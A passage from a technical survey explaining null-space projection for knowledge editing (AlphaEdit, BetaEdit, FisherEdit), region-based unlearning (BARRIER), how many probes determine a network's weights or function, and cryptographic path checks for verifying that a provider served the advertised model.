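3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the protected vectors extend in each. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a cutoff τ, as the columns of a matrix U.
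4. Form the projector P = UUᵀ, and replace every proposed update ΔW with ΔW P.

If the kept eigenvalues are all exactly zero, the protected preactivations do not move. Otherwise the squared errors, added up over all the protected vectors, satisfy

‖ΔW P Z‖_F² ≤ τ · ‖ΔW P‖_F².

Even with a fixed eigenvalue cutoff, the error can grow in proportion to the size of the weight change. For the vectors (3, 0) and (3, 0.1), the eigenvalues of C are about 18 and 0.005, so a cutoff of 0.01 treats the second direction, roughly (−0.017, 1), as null. A weight change of length 1 along this direction moves the two preactivations by about −0.05 and 0.05, which may be harmless, but a change of length 100 moves them by about −5 and 5.

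The effect of the cutoff also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation multiplies the eigenvalues by four, so the same τ protects more directions in one model than in another.

Three methods from continual learning differ mainly in how they maintain the projector. Orthogonal weight modification, from 2019, updates it recursively as new inputs arrive, without storing the old ones. Gradient projection memory, from 2021, stores a basis for the large directions after each task and removes those directions from later gradients. Adam-NSCL, also from 2021, computes the feature covariance and projects the steps of Adam, a common training algorithm, onto its small directions. In all three, each protected task leaves fewer directions in which later tasks can change the weights.

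### AlphaEdit

The best-known application to language models is knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model without retraining it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a null-space projection to the existing locate-then-edit family of methods.

These methods treat the second matrix W of a feed-forward block as a memory. Its input at the last token of a subject, such as "France", is a key k, and its output Wk is a value from which later layers extract the fact. To change the fact, they use gradient descent to search for a new value v* that makes the model give the desired answer, then change W so that it maps k to v*.

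An edit of this kind can disturb every other fact that passes through W. MEMIT, which AlphaEdit builds on, limits the damage by penalizing changes to the outputs for a large set of other keys. AlphaEdit replaces the penalty with a projection. It takes its protected keys from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and removes from the update all directions whose eigenvalue is above 0.01.

For a single edit with no earlier ones, the solution simplifies to

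ΔW = u(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + ‖Pk‖²), with u = v* − Wk.

Apart from the 1 in the denominator, this is the formula for shifting the preactivation on one input while preserving it on another. The vector Pk is the part of the new key that lies outside the protected directions. The 1 comes from a penalty on the size of the update, which keeps ΔW small when Pk is short. The edit therefore achieves a share ‖Pk‖²/(1 + ‖Pk‖²) of the intended shift u. This share is 90% when ‖Pk‖² is 9, 20% when it is 0.25, and zero when the key lies entirely within the protected directions, so such a key cannot be edited.

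For sequential edits, a further term penalises changes to the outputs for previously edited keys. The projector stays the same because it depends only on the Wikipedia sample.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama 3 8B and two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. On CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts, they counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In Llama 3, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of edits, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The model edited with AlphaEdit also kept its original scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits, while models edited with the other methods scored close to zero after 2,000.

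The protection was still incomplete in these results. On questions about related subjects whose facts should not have changed, Llama 3 gave the correct answer the higher probability 89.5% of the time before editing and 67.9% afterwards. With MEMIT, the figure fell to 51.6%. Exact preservation would have kept it at 89.5% on questions whose keys were protected.

### After thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the 2,000-edit experiments with the original code and got almost the same success rates. They then continued to 10,000 edits.

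| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A model that ranked the old and new answers at random would score 50%, so by 5,000 edits all four had lost the edited facts. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's later recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. General ability also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell which requests to refuse dropped sharply after about 5,000.

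They also tried AlphaEdit on other architectures, and it worked on Qwen2.5-3B but not on Phi-3 or Gemma-2. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about the projection, because that model barely distinguished right from wrong answers in this test even before editing. For Gemma-2, they suspect a normalisation step that follows the edited matrix. This step could well stop an edit from having its intended effect, but it can't weaken the protection, because if the matrix's output on a protected input is unchanged, the normalised output is unchanged too.

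*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) offers a better explanation for the long-run failure. The covariance matrix of the protected keys typically has full rank, so its null space contains only zero and AlphaEdit's guarantee applies to no nonzero update. The method instead uses directions with small eigenvalues, where every edit slightly changes the protected outputs. Liu and colleagues measured this change as ‖ΔW K_0‖_F, where the columns of K_0 are the protected keys. It grew steadily over 2,000 edits and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT uses no projection.

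Their test was harder than the original because they made edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. In Llama 3, AlphaEdit's success rate on CounterFact was 97.3% after 300 edits and zero after 5,000. A version of MEMIT that also protected earlier edits still scored 87.1% after 5,000 edits, but fell to zero by 10,000. The success rate again fell less in GPT-J, where AlphaEdit scored 82.6% after 10,000 edits.

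BetaEdit restores the penalty on changes to the protected outputs, because the projection does not prevent all of them, and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits so that it also covers the facts edited so far. With both repairs, 73.2% of edits to Llama 3 succeeded after 10,000 edits, but with only one of them, the success rate was already zero after 5,000. The method relies on different edits having fairly different keys. When Liu and colleagues took the key from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of from the subject, the model collapsed within 2,000 edits even with earlier edits protected.

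Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the projection has much effect. In Llama 3 8B, where the edited matrix has 14,336 inputs, only a few dozen directions exceed AlphaEdit's cutoff, so the projector is almost the identity matrix and Pk is almost k. Switching off the projection made little difference across most of the settings they tried. The strength of the penalty on the update's size mattered far more. When the penalty was very weak, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, even with the projector in place.

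Yang and colleagues also compared scores averaged over edit success, success on paraphrased questions and preservation of related facts. After about 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit and a plain penalty on the size of the update, with no projection, both scored 87.7. Their own method, which penalises each weight according to its estimated importance for the model's predictions, scored 88.8, only 0.3 points above AlphaEdit with a better-chosen penalty.

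As Yang and colleagues lowered the cutoff to make it stricter, the edits did less damage to related facts but succeeded much less often, because the directions that carry existing facts also carry part of the new keys. Separating two similar inputs involves the same tradeoff, but here the new keys must be separated from a hundred thousand inputs.

The two critiques are compatible. On a large, varied sample of text, no change to such a matrix preserves the activations exactly, but a very large set of changes has little effect on most inputs. A single edit stays within that set with or without a projector, probably because its key is nearly perpendicular to most others. Over many edits, the accumulated change must also stay within the set. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) followed Llama 3 through 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and found that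 the dominant singular directions of the edited weights barely moved at first but had rotated far from their original positions by the end. The decline in general ability closely tracked this rotation.

Even a perfect projector would protect only the keys used to build it. As *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out, those keys are a finite sample, so they give only an estimate of the directions that the model's knowledge occupies. If a fact's key has a component outside the sampled directions, that component is unprotected.

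### Protecting regions instead of points

One response is to protect whole regions of activation space, including unsampled vectors. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for machine unlearning, the task of removing a concept from a trained model while leaving everything else intact.

Requiring the layer's output to stay exactly the same throughout a region that extends at least a little in every direction would rule out any change to the weights. Such a region contains d linearly independent vectors, and ΔW z = 0 for all of them only if ΔW is zero. BARRIER therefore limits how far the output can drift across the region.

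The method records a layer's inputs on examples of the unwanted concept and finds the few directions in which they vary most. In those directions it draws a box around the middle 90% of the values, where the erasure is meant to act. The method protects two other boxes, one below the first in every coordinate and one above. It sets their outer edges from the range of all the data, including examples to be retained.

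For a linear layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each output's drift over a box. Suppose a row of the weight change is (0.1, −0.2), and the box runs from 2 to 5 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 3 in the second. The lowest drift is 0.1 · 2 − 0.2 · 3 = −0.4 and the highest is 0.1 · 5 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.3. BARRIER squares both ends, sums them over all outputs, and penalises the total during training. Miksa and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the squared drift at every point in the box. Separate penalties discourage a shift common to all inputs and changes in directions where the concept does not vary.

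The two protected boxes don't cover everything outside the central box, because a point can be below the central box in one coordinate and above it in another. A second theorem covers such points, but its bound weakens in proportion to their distance from the average activation of the unwanted concept. The same theorem applies inside the central box, so strong protection outside also limits how much the layer can change where the erasure is supposed to happen. This is unavoidable for a linear map, because if the drift is small on both sides of a region, it is also small in between.

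In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, BARRIER reduced nudity detections on a set of 4,703 prompts from 743 to 17. On a newer generator, Flux.1, detections fell from 605 to 171, the lowest count among the methods compared. Images for ordinary prompts still matched their descriptions about as well as before, but FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images, rose from 14.1 to 16.6 for Stable Diffusion and from 21.3 to 31.1 for Flux. In an image classifier, where the method protected only the final layer, accuracy on the erased class fell to zero and accuracy on the others changed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

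The theorems bound how much one layer's response to a given input can drift, but that input may also change if an earlier layer has changed. The theorems also don't establish whether the concept is gone. One of the attacks that Miksa and colleagues ran against the edited Stable Diffusion recovered nudity in 38% of attempts.

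## How many observations fix the weights or the function

An input that rules out a weight change also lets an observer tell the original weights from the changed ones. The constraints that limit someone editing the weights therefore help an observer infer them from probe inputs. The number of probes needed depends on the activation function σ, on whether the observer sees the hidden activations or only the outputs, and on whether the goal is to find the weights or just the function.

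### Recovering weights from hidden activations

The strongest result of Sarangi and colleagues covers feedforward networks with biases whose activation function has three properties:

- **Analytic.** Near every point, a convergent power series gives the function's values. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere.
- **Injective.** An observer can undo σ and recover each preactivation from its activation.
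- **Not a polynomial.** No finite sum of powers equals σ.

Tanh and the sigmoid have all three properties. Sine is not injective, and ReLU is neither analytic nor injective.

The theorem applies when the probes outnumber both the input entries and the neurons in each hidden layer. For almost every choice of probes and weights, no other weights then produce the same activations on those probes. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. If the digit classifier used tanh and had biases, 785 probes would fix all 669,706 of its weights.

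The proof doubles as a recovery procedure, which handles each layer separately:

1. Write the layer's inputs on the N probes as the columns of a matrix, and append a 1 to each column for the bias.
2. Apply the inverse of σ to the layer's activations, which gives its preactivations.
3. Solve the linear equations that connect the two, using the pseudoinverse.

A network with one input, one tanh neuron and one linear output has four weights, counting biases. Suppose its hidden activations on the inputs 0 and 1 are 0.462 and 0.905, and its outputs are −0.076 and 0.810. The inverse of tanh gives preactivations of 0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron has bias 0.5 and weight 1. The output rises by 0.886 when the activation rises by 0.443, so the output weight is 2 and the output bias is −1.

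The equations have a single solution if the matrix from step 1 has full row rank, and this is why σ must not be a polynomial. If σ were the identity, three hidden neurons with one input would all compute linear functions of that input. Their activation vectors, with the appended 1, would have rank at most 2 on any number of probes, which is too low to determine the four unknown weights of each neuron in the next layer.

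To show that other analytic functions avoid this problem, Sarangi and colleagues consider K different inputs to a layer. Suppose some combination of a neuron's K activations, with coefficients c_1, …, c_K, were zero whatever the neuron's weights. Choose a direction along which the inputs have K different coordinates t_1, …, t_K. Expanding σ as a power series then gives

c_1 t_1^k + … + c_K t_K^k = 0, for k = 0, …, K−1.

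If the K numbers t_n are all different, the full set of these equations forces every coefficient to be zero. No combination with a nonzero coefficient satisfies them all, so almost any choice of neurons gives a matrix of full rank. A polynomial would give only some of these equations, because its higher derivatives are zero.

Some of the exceptional weights occur in practice. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, their activations always match, and only the sum of their outgoing weights can be recovered. If pruning has set all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero, its activation is constant, and its outgoing weights have the same effect as biases in the next layer.

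Ordinary images may also be worse probes than random noise, because many of them share black pixels. Rounding is another obstacle, since 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(10) to exactly 1, where the inverse of tanh is infinite.

### Why fewer probes fail

With one fewer probe, recovery can fail completely. When a network with one input, m tanh neurons and one output runs on m probes, its output layer receives m vectors of m + 1 entries each, including the appended 1. Some nonzero change δ to that layer's weights and bias therefore preserves the output on every probe.

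This changes the function for almost all weights. If every tanh neuron has a nonzero incoming weight and no two cross zero at the same input, the m activations and the constant 1 are linearly independent functions, so the added combination is nonzero somewhere. In the four-weight network with a single probe at 0, raising the output weight by 1 and lowering the output bias by 0.462 preserves the output at the probe. The argument works for any m probes, and because δ can be scaled down, some of the alternative weights are arbitrarily close to the original ones.

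For analytic activation functions that are not injective, such as sine, Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker result. If a network has q weights in total and q_max in its largest layer, hidden activations on q + q_max + 1 generic probes determine the function it computes. For the digit classifier, that is 1,071,627 probes. This result holds for all weights, while the first theorem has exceptions.

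### Outputs alone

Outputs alone cannot determine a network's weights, because swapping two neurons changes no output, but they can determine the function the network computes. For an analytic network with q weights, the outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the output on every other input. The same 2q + 1 inputs work for every setting of the weights.

The number 2q + 1 comes from a dimension count. All pairs of weight configurations form a space of 2q dimensions, and the pairs that compute different functions but agree on every probe so far form a subset of it. A typical new probe separates most of the pairs remaining in this subset and lowers its dimension by at least one. After 2q probes the subset has dimension at most zero, and one more probe empties it. The rigorous proof uses the Finite Witness Theorem, which Amir and colleagues published in 2023.

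The digit classifier would need 1,339,413 probes, about 1,700 times as many as with hidden activations. The theorem does not use the fact that each probe returns ten numbers, so fewer might be enough for this network. But in general the bound is nearly the best possible. For networks with one hidden layer of sine neurons, Sarangi and colleagues construct an open set of ways to choose 2q − 2 probes on which two different networks agree.

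The theorem guarantees that any network matching all the outputs exactly computes the right function. It doesn't give a method for finding such a network, and it doesn't cover networks that match the outputs only approximately.

### A function that is zero on every probe

For ReLU networks, no finite set of probes is enough. Take the eleven probes 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 and the network

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.51) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.59).

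A ReLU network can compute a "hat" function that is zero up to 0.51, rises to 0.04 at 0.55, and falls back to zero at 0.59. This function is zero at every probe, as is a network whose output weights are all zero. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the peak to 40 without changing the values at the probes. Adding more probes only forces the hat to be narrower, because any finite set of probes leaves gaps. An analytic function cannot have this shape, because if it is zero on an interval, it is zero everywhere.

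In a network with two hidden layers, observing the hidden activations as well as the output can still leave the function undetermined. Let the first layer compute a_1 = ReLU(x − 0.55) and a_2 = ReLU(0.55 − x), let the second compute ReLU(0.04 − a_1 − a_2), and multiply the result by an output weight v. The second-layer neuron is off on all eleven probes, so the whole execution trace is the same for every v, but the output at x = 0.55 is 0.04v.

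### Agreement on most inputs

What random probes can establish is that two ReLU networks agree on most inputs. Suppose an observer draws N probes independently from some distribution, and the possible weights lie in a closed, bounded set. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network that matches the target's outputs on all the probes also matches its output on all but a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution, provided that

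N ≥ (6/ε) · (qL ln(48eL(H + 1)/ε) + ln(2/δ)).

Here L is the number of layers, H is the number of hidden neurons and e ≈ 2.718. If the networks match in all their activations on the probes, a smaller number is enough:

N ≥ (6/ε) · (q ln(24e(H + m)/ε) + ln(2/δ)),

where m is the number of outputs. In that case the hidden activations also agree on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The main saving is the factor L, so hidden activations help most in deep networks.

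With ε and δ both at 1%, the digit classifier would need about 21 billion probes with outputs alone and 6.3 billion with hidden activations. The numbers are large because the guarantee covers every alternative network at once. If there is only one alternative, chosen in advance and differing on 1% of inputs, as in random testing of a served model, 459 probes would detect a difference with 99% probability.

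Learning a single property of a network takes far fewer probes. Sarangi and colleagues trained HiddenProbe to predict properties such as test accuracy from a network's activations on learned probes. For image classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers, HiddenProbe's ranking of the networks by accuracy had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect. An earlier method that used only outputs reached 0.873. In tests with 16 to 256 probes, HiddenProbe matched or beat the output-only method with at most half as many probes.

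### Attention layers

The structure of attention makes recovery easier. In a layer with one head, the output depends on two matrices, M for the attention scores and W for the information passed on. M has no effect on a one-token probe, so the output reveals W directly. A longer probe then reveals M.

Suppose each token is a single number. The one-token probe 1 gives an output of 3, so W = 3. On the two-token probe (0, 1), the second token's output is 2.25. The first token is 0 and contributes nothing to this output, so the second token's attention weight on itself is 2.25/3 = 0.75, and its weight on the first token is 0.25. The corresponding scores are M and 0, so M = ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. With d-dimensional tokens, this method takes d one-token probes and one probe of d + 1 tokens, as long as W is invertible.

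Sarangi and colleagues prove that if an observer sees the output of every layer in a multi-layer network, d(2H + 1) + 1 probes are enough to determine what each layer computes on sequences of any length, for almost all weights. Here d is the dimension and H is the maximum number of heads per layer. With 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads, this takes 266,241 probes of at most 129 tokens, however many layers there are. If the observer sees only the network's output, the general bound is about 132 million probes for a single layer of this size with 128-dimensional heads, and it grows with each added layer.

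The theorem covers pure attention layers without a causal mask, feed-forward blocks or normalisation, so it does not apply directly to a language model. Its result is also about functions, not the separate query and key matrices. For a network with several layers, the recovery method fits each layer numerically, with no guarantee that the fit will succeed.

### What the function reveals about ReLU weights

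Suppose an observer knows a ReLU network's output on every possible input. In the example network, with incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and output weights (2, 5), the observer can find the line where each neuron switches on or off, because the gradient of the output jumps there. The jump is 2 · (1, 1) = (2, 2) across the line x_1 + x_2 = 0 and 5 · (1, −1) = (5, −5) across x_1 = x_2.

Each jump gives the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, not each factor separately, and the creases do not put the neurons in any order, so the rescaling and reordering symmetries remain.

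A crease also does not determine on which side its neuron is active. Because ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights preserves the crease and subtracts a linear function from the output. In the example, reversing the first neuron subtracts 2x_1 + 2x_2, reversing the second subtracts 5x_1 − 5x_2, and reversing both subtracts 7x_1 − 3x_2. None of these functions is identically zero, so knowing the function the network computes rules out all three reversals.

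Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a weight configuration identifiable if every other configuration that computes the same function differs from it only by reordering and positive rescaling. They call any other symmetry hidden. The example network's weights are identifiable.

### Hidden symmetries

A hidden symmetry can arise from a coincidence among the weights. Take three ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), all with output weight 1. Reversing the signs of all the incoming weights subtracts x_1 + x_2 − x_1 − x_2 = 0 from the output, so the function stays the same. On the input (1, 2), the activations change from (1, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 3), but the output is still 3.

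In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) classify parameter symmetries for networks with one hidden layer. They split ReLU(t) into |t|/2 + t/2. The first part depends only on the location and sharpness of the neuron's crease, and the second parts add up to one linear function across all neurons. Their symmetries connect two ReLU networks exactly when the total sharpness at each crease and the linear function both match.

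The catalogue also includes neurons that duplicate each other and groups of neurons whose effects cancel. Spare neurons therefore give a network more ways to compute the same function, often with very different hidden activations.

With two hidden layers, a symmetry can exist without any exact coincidence. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe one that occurs when the second hidden layer hides a crease made by the first. Suppose the first layer computes a_1 = ReLU(x_1) and a_2 = ReLU(x_2), and the network's output is

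ReLU(a_1 − a_2 − 1).

The first neuron makes a crease at x_1 = 0, but the last neuron is on only when x_1 is greater than 1, so the crease never appears in the output and we can move it. Suppose we raise the first neuron's bias from 0 to 5 and lower the last neuron's bias from −1 to −6. Wherever the last neuron is on, a_1 has risen by exactly 5, which the new bias cancels. Everywhere else, the last neuron stays off. On (3, 1), a_1 changes from 3 to 8, but the output is still 1. Any shift of −1 or more in the first neuron's bias also works, as long as the last neuron's bias shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction.

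This symmetry depends only on the signs of some weights and biases, so it survives small changes to any of them. For networks with two hidden layers, in which the first has at least two neurons and no more neurons than the input has entries, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a complete test. A generic network is not identifiable exactly when its second hidden layer has one of these sign patterns:

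- **A neuron with only negative weights and a negative bias.** It is always off, so its weights can change freely as long as it stays off.
- **A neuron with only positive weights and a positive bias.** It never switches off, so a shift in its bias can be offset in the output biases.
- **The same single positive weight in every neuron.** Every neuron in the layer has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and its other weights and its bias are negative. This is the hidden crease.

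If the signs are random and both hidden layers have two neurons, 34 of the 64 sign patterns avoid all three cases, so 53% of networks are identifiable. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, about 99% are identifiable. Training does not produce random signs, so these symmetries may be either more or less common in trained networks.

The test also leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two generic networks of this type are equivalent everywhere, but it does not extend simply to deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable on its own, but all three together are not. The earlier layers can restrict the inputs that reach a later one, so that a neuron that would change state for some inputs never does so in the full network.

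### Which architectures can be identifiable

Earlier results covered only certain network shapes. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, considered networks in which each layer has at least two neurons and is no wider than the one before. They proved that some open set of weights is identifiable as long as the weights they are compared with are also generic. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, found weights without hidden symmetries for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Their experiments at random initialisation suggested that hidden symmetries become more common with depth and rarer with width.

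A network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 200 neurons fits neither description, but Grillo and Montúfar also cover this case. They prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of weights that are identifiable against any alternative weights, generic or not.

Grillo and Montúfar's proof relies on how creases bend. Creases from the first layer are straight, while a second-layer crease changes direction where it crosses a first-layer one, because the second layer's input changes slope there. The bends therefore show which neurons belong to earlier layers. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which every crease is visible and crosses those of the neighbouring layers, then show that small changes to the weights preserve this arrangement.

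The theorem does not establish that a typical or trained network is identifiable, because an open set has positive volume but can still be a small part of the weight space. Removing unnecessary neurons does not guarantee identifiability either. The same architecture can also have an open set of weights with continuous hidden symmetries, even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function.

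### Functional dimension and local identifiability

The rank of the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to its weights counts the independent ways that small weight changes can alter the output on one input. The network's functional dimension is the largest rank this matrix can have when it covers the outputs on any finite set of inputs. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest value over all weight settings.

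The smallest example is v · ReLU(wx), with v and w positive. For positive x, the output is vwx, and its gradient with respect to (w, v) is x times the vector (v, w). For negative x, the gradient is zero. The outputs depend only on the product vw, so adding more inputs never raises the rank of the Jacobian above 1.

Grillo and Montúfar prove that the functional dimension of any architecture their theorem covers is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron removes one dimension because its weights can be rescaled without changing the function, and at the best weight settings nothing else reduces the dimension. For the digit classifier with biases, this gives 669,706 − 1,024 = 668,682. Particular networks can have a lower functional dimension, for example if some of their neurons are always off.

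Each image provides ten outputs, so reaching the full value takes at least 66,869 images. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the classifier's weights could change in ways other than rescaling and still produce exactly the same class scores on all of them.

A network's weights are locally identifiable from a finite set of inputs if every sufficiently close network with the same outputs on those inputs differs only by rescaling. The example network's weights are locally identifiable from the inputs (1, 2), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), which give outputs 6, 7, 11 and 2. As long as the same neurons are on for each input, these outputs give four linear equations for the products of the incoming and outgoing weights, and the only solution is (2, 2) and (5, −5).

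*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives two general tests, both rank conditions, that apply after some weights are fixed to remove the rescaling freedom. The first condition is necessary for the remaining weights to be locally identifiable, and the second, stronger condition is sufficient. A computer can check both using backpropagation.

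Weights can be locally identifiable even when distant weights fit the same observations. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute |x − a|, where a is the only adjustable number. If the output at x = 0 is 1, then a is either 1 or −1. Each solution is locally identifiable, but telling them apart requires another probe. For ReLU networks in general, the hat function shows that no finite number of probes rules out every distant alternative.

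| What the observer sees | Type of network | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| All activations on more generic probes than the largest input or hidden width | Feedforward, with tanh or sigmoid | Almost all weight configurations, exactly |
| All activations on q + q_max + 1 generic probes | Feedforward, with any analytic σ | The function |
| Outputs on 2q + 1 generic probes | Any analytic network | The function |
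| Every layer's output on d(2H + 1) + 1 suitable probes | Attention layers only | What each layer computes, for almost all weights |
| Outputs on any finite set of probes | ReLU | Not the function in general |
| Outputs on enough random probes | ReLU, with bounded weights | The output on most inputs, with high probability |
| Outputs on a sample that passes the sufficient rank test | ReLU | The weights among nearby alternatives, up to rescaling |
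| Outputs on every input | ReLU, identifiable | The weights, up to reordering and rescaling |
| Outputs on every input | ReLU, with hidden symmetries | The function, but not the weights even up to reordering and rescaling |

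## Checking which model produced an answer

Most people use large models through a company's servers, so they see the answers but never the weights or activations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can quietly run a different model from the one it advertises, such as a smaller or more heavily compressed one. This is hard to notice from the answers alone.

Model substitution happens in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models, and found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services. They ran fingerprint tests, which compare a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, on 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service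 and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprint tests are statistical, so a failure is evidence of substitution, not proof. Checking the model's computation would be more direct.

### What a matching trace implies

Suppose a server returns its whole execution trace along with the answer. The trace includes the output, so if the trace matches the promised model's trace on the customer's query, the answer must match too.

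Equal traces do not imply equal weights, because a large set of different weights produces the same activations on a given input. One altered version of the example network has the same trace as the original on (1, 2), but outputs −69,958 instead of 7 on (1, 0). A passed check therefore supports the answer the customer received, but does not show how the server's model would answer other queries.

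A customer with access to the promised weights can check a trace one neuron at a time, because each activation must equal what those weights produce from the previous layer's activations. If the trace starts from the customer's own query and every neuron passes, it matches the promised model's trace. This follows from the same layer-by-layer argument that showed the activation-preserving set is a product. But checking every neuron takes as much work as running the model, so a practical method can check only a few.

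### Checking one random path

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a single chain of neurons from the output back to the input. Their method relies on commitments, which are short strings that each fix a long list of numbers so nobody can change the list later without being caught.

The server commits to the list using a Merkle tree. It hashes each piece of the list, which gives a short code that in practice no other data will produce. It then hashes these codes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left, which is the commitment. To reveal one piece later, the server sends that piece and the hashes needed to recompute the commitment. For a list of a million pieces, that is 20 hashes.

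The check has five steps:

1. After training, a trusted party publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The customer sends a query, and the server returns the output and a commitment to the trace.
3. The customer sends a random number that selects a path. It starts at one output neuron, moves to one of the neurons that feed into it, and continues back to the input.
4. For each neuron on the path, the server reveals the activation, all the activations that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
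5. The customer checks these values against the two commitments and recomputes each activation on the path.

Suppose the server has committed to the example network, with hidden weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and output weights (2, 5), but runs a substitute whose first hidden neuron has weights (1, 0). On (1, 2), the substitute has hidden activations (1, 0) and output 2, while the committed network would output 6. The output neuron passes the check, since 2 · 1 + 5 · 0 = 2. The path then continues to one of the two hidden neurons at random, so a single path detects this substitute half the time. At the first neuron, the committed weights give 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 1, and the customer rejects the answer. At the second, they give 0, as claimed, and the answer passes.

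A path tests a neuron in every layer and ends at the query, which the customer already knows. Checking a single random neuron would be simpler, but models in Anchuri and colleagues' experiments differed mainly in their later layers, so a neuron from an early layer would usually pass even if a different model had produced the answer.

An answer can fail the check and still be correct. If the server had swapped the example's two hidden neurons, along with their weights, its output would be correct on every input. But on (1, 2) its hidden activations would be (0, 3), and applying the committed output weights to them gives 15 instead of 6, so the check would fail.

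### Trace separation

The path check works well only if a substitute's trace is wrong in many places. Anchuri and colleagues call this assumption trace separation. Draw a model, a substitute and a query at random from stated distributions. The assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − ε_sep, the following holds:

if the outputs differ by at least δ_out, then the traces differ by at least δ_trace.

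The test must also be able to find the difference. Whenever the traces differ by at least δ_trace, it should accept with probability at most ε_tst. The main theorem states that if both conditions hold, the probability that a substitute's output is off by more than δ_out and still passes is at most

ε_sep + ε_tst.

Such an answer can pass only if the traces are unusually close or the test misses a real difference between them. If the first has a probability of at most 1% and the second at most 5%, the answer passes with a probability of at most 6%.

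The theorem covers a provider that runs another model and commits to that model's actual trace. It gives no guarantee for substitutes whose outputs are closer than δ_out. No theorem guarantees trace separation for trained networks, so Anchuri and colleagues tested this assumption empirically on two kinds of model.

The first was ResNet-18, an image classifier. One copy distinguished dogs from cats, and another dogs from squirrels. They ran both on 3,522 photographs of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each photograph, 176,100 in total. For each neuron on a path, they fed each model's activations from the previous layer through the first model's weights and took the difference between the results. They call this difference the separation value. Its average over a path was never below 0.070.

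The two classifiers' traces differed on these photographs, even though both were trained to answer "dog" and their outputs mostly agreed. The traces of two cat-and-dog classifiers trained on different photographs of dogs also differed, by at least 0.081. Networks with matching traces on an input certainly exist, but ordinary training did not produce them here.

The second test compared the base version of the language model Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weight matrices differ from the base model's by about 5% on average. On 25 short texts, the mean separation value rose from 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. The substitution is realistic, but the test covered only one pair of models and very few texts.

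The separation value also differs from what the customer checks. In the small example, the first hidden neuron fails the check but has a separation value of 0, because both networks receive the same input, while the output neuron passes but has a value of |6 − 2| = 4. Anchuri and colleagues say their test never failed when they compared models with very different behaviour. This is more direct evidence for the check than the separation values, which do not measure its error rate.

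They leave open full soundness for language models, a guarantee that would hold however the provider had produced the output and the trace. They say the chance of detection can be very low in this setting. If a trace is wrong at only one neuron in a layer of N, a single random path finds that neuron with probability 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, this is about 0.02%, and it would take roughly 2,800 independent paths to have a 50% chance of finding it.

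### The price of a stronger guarantee

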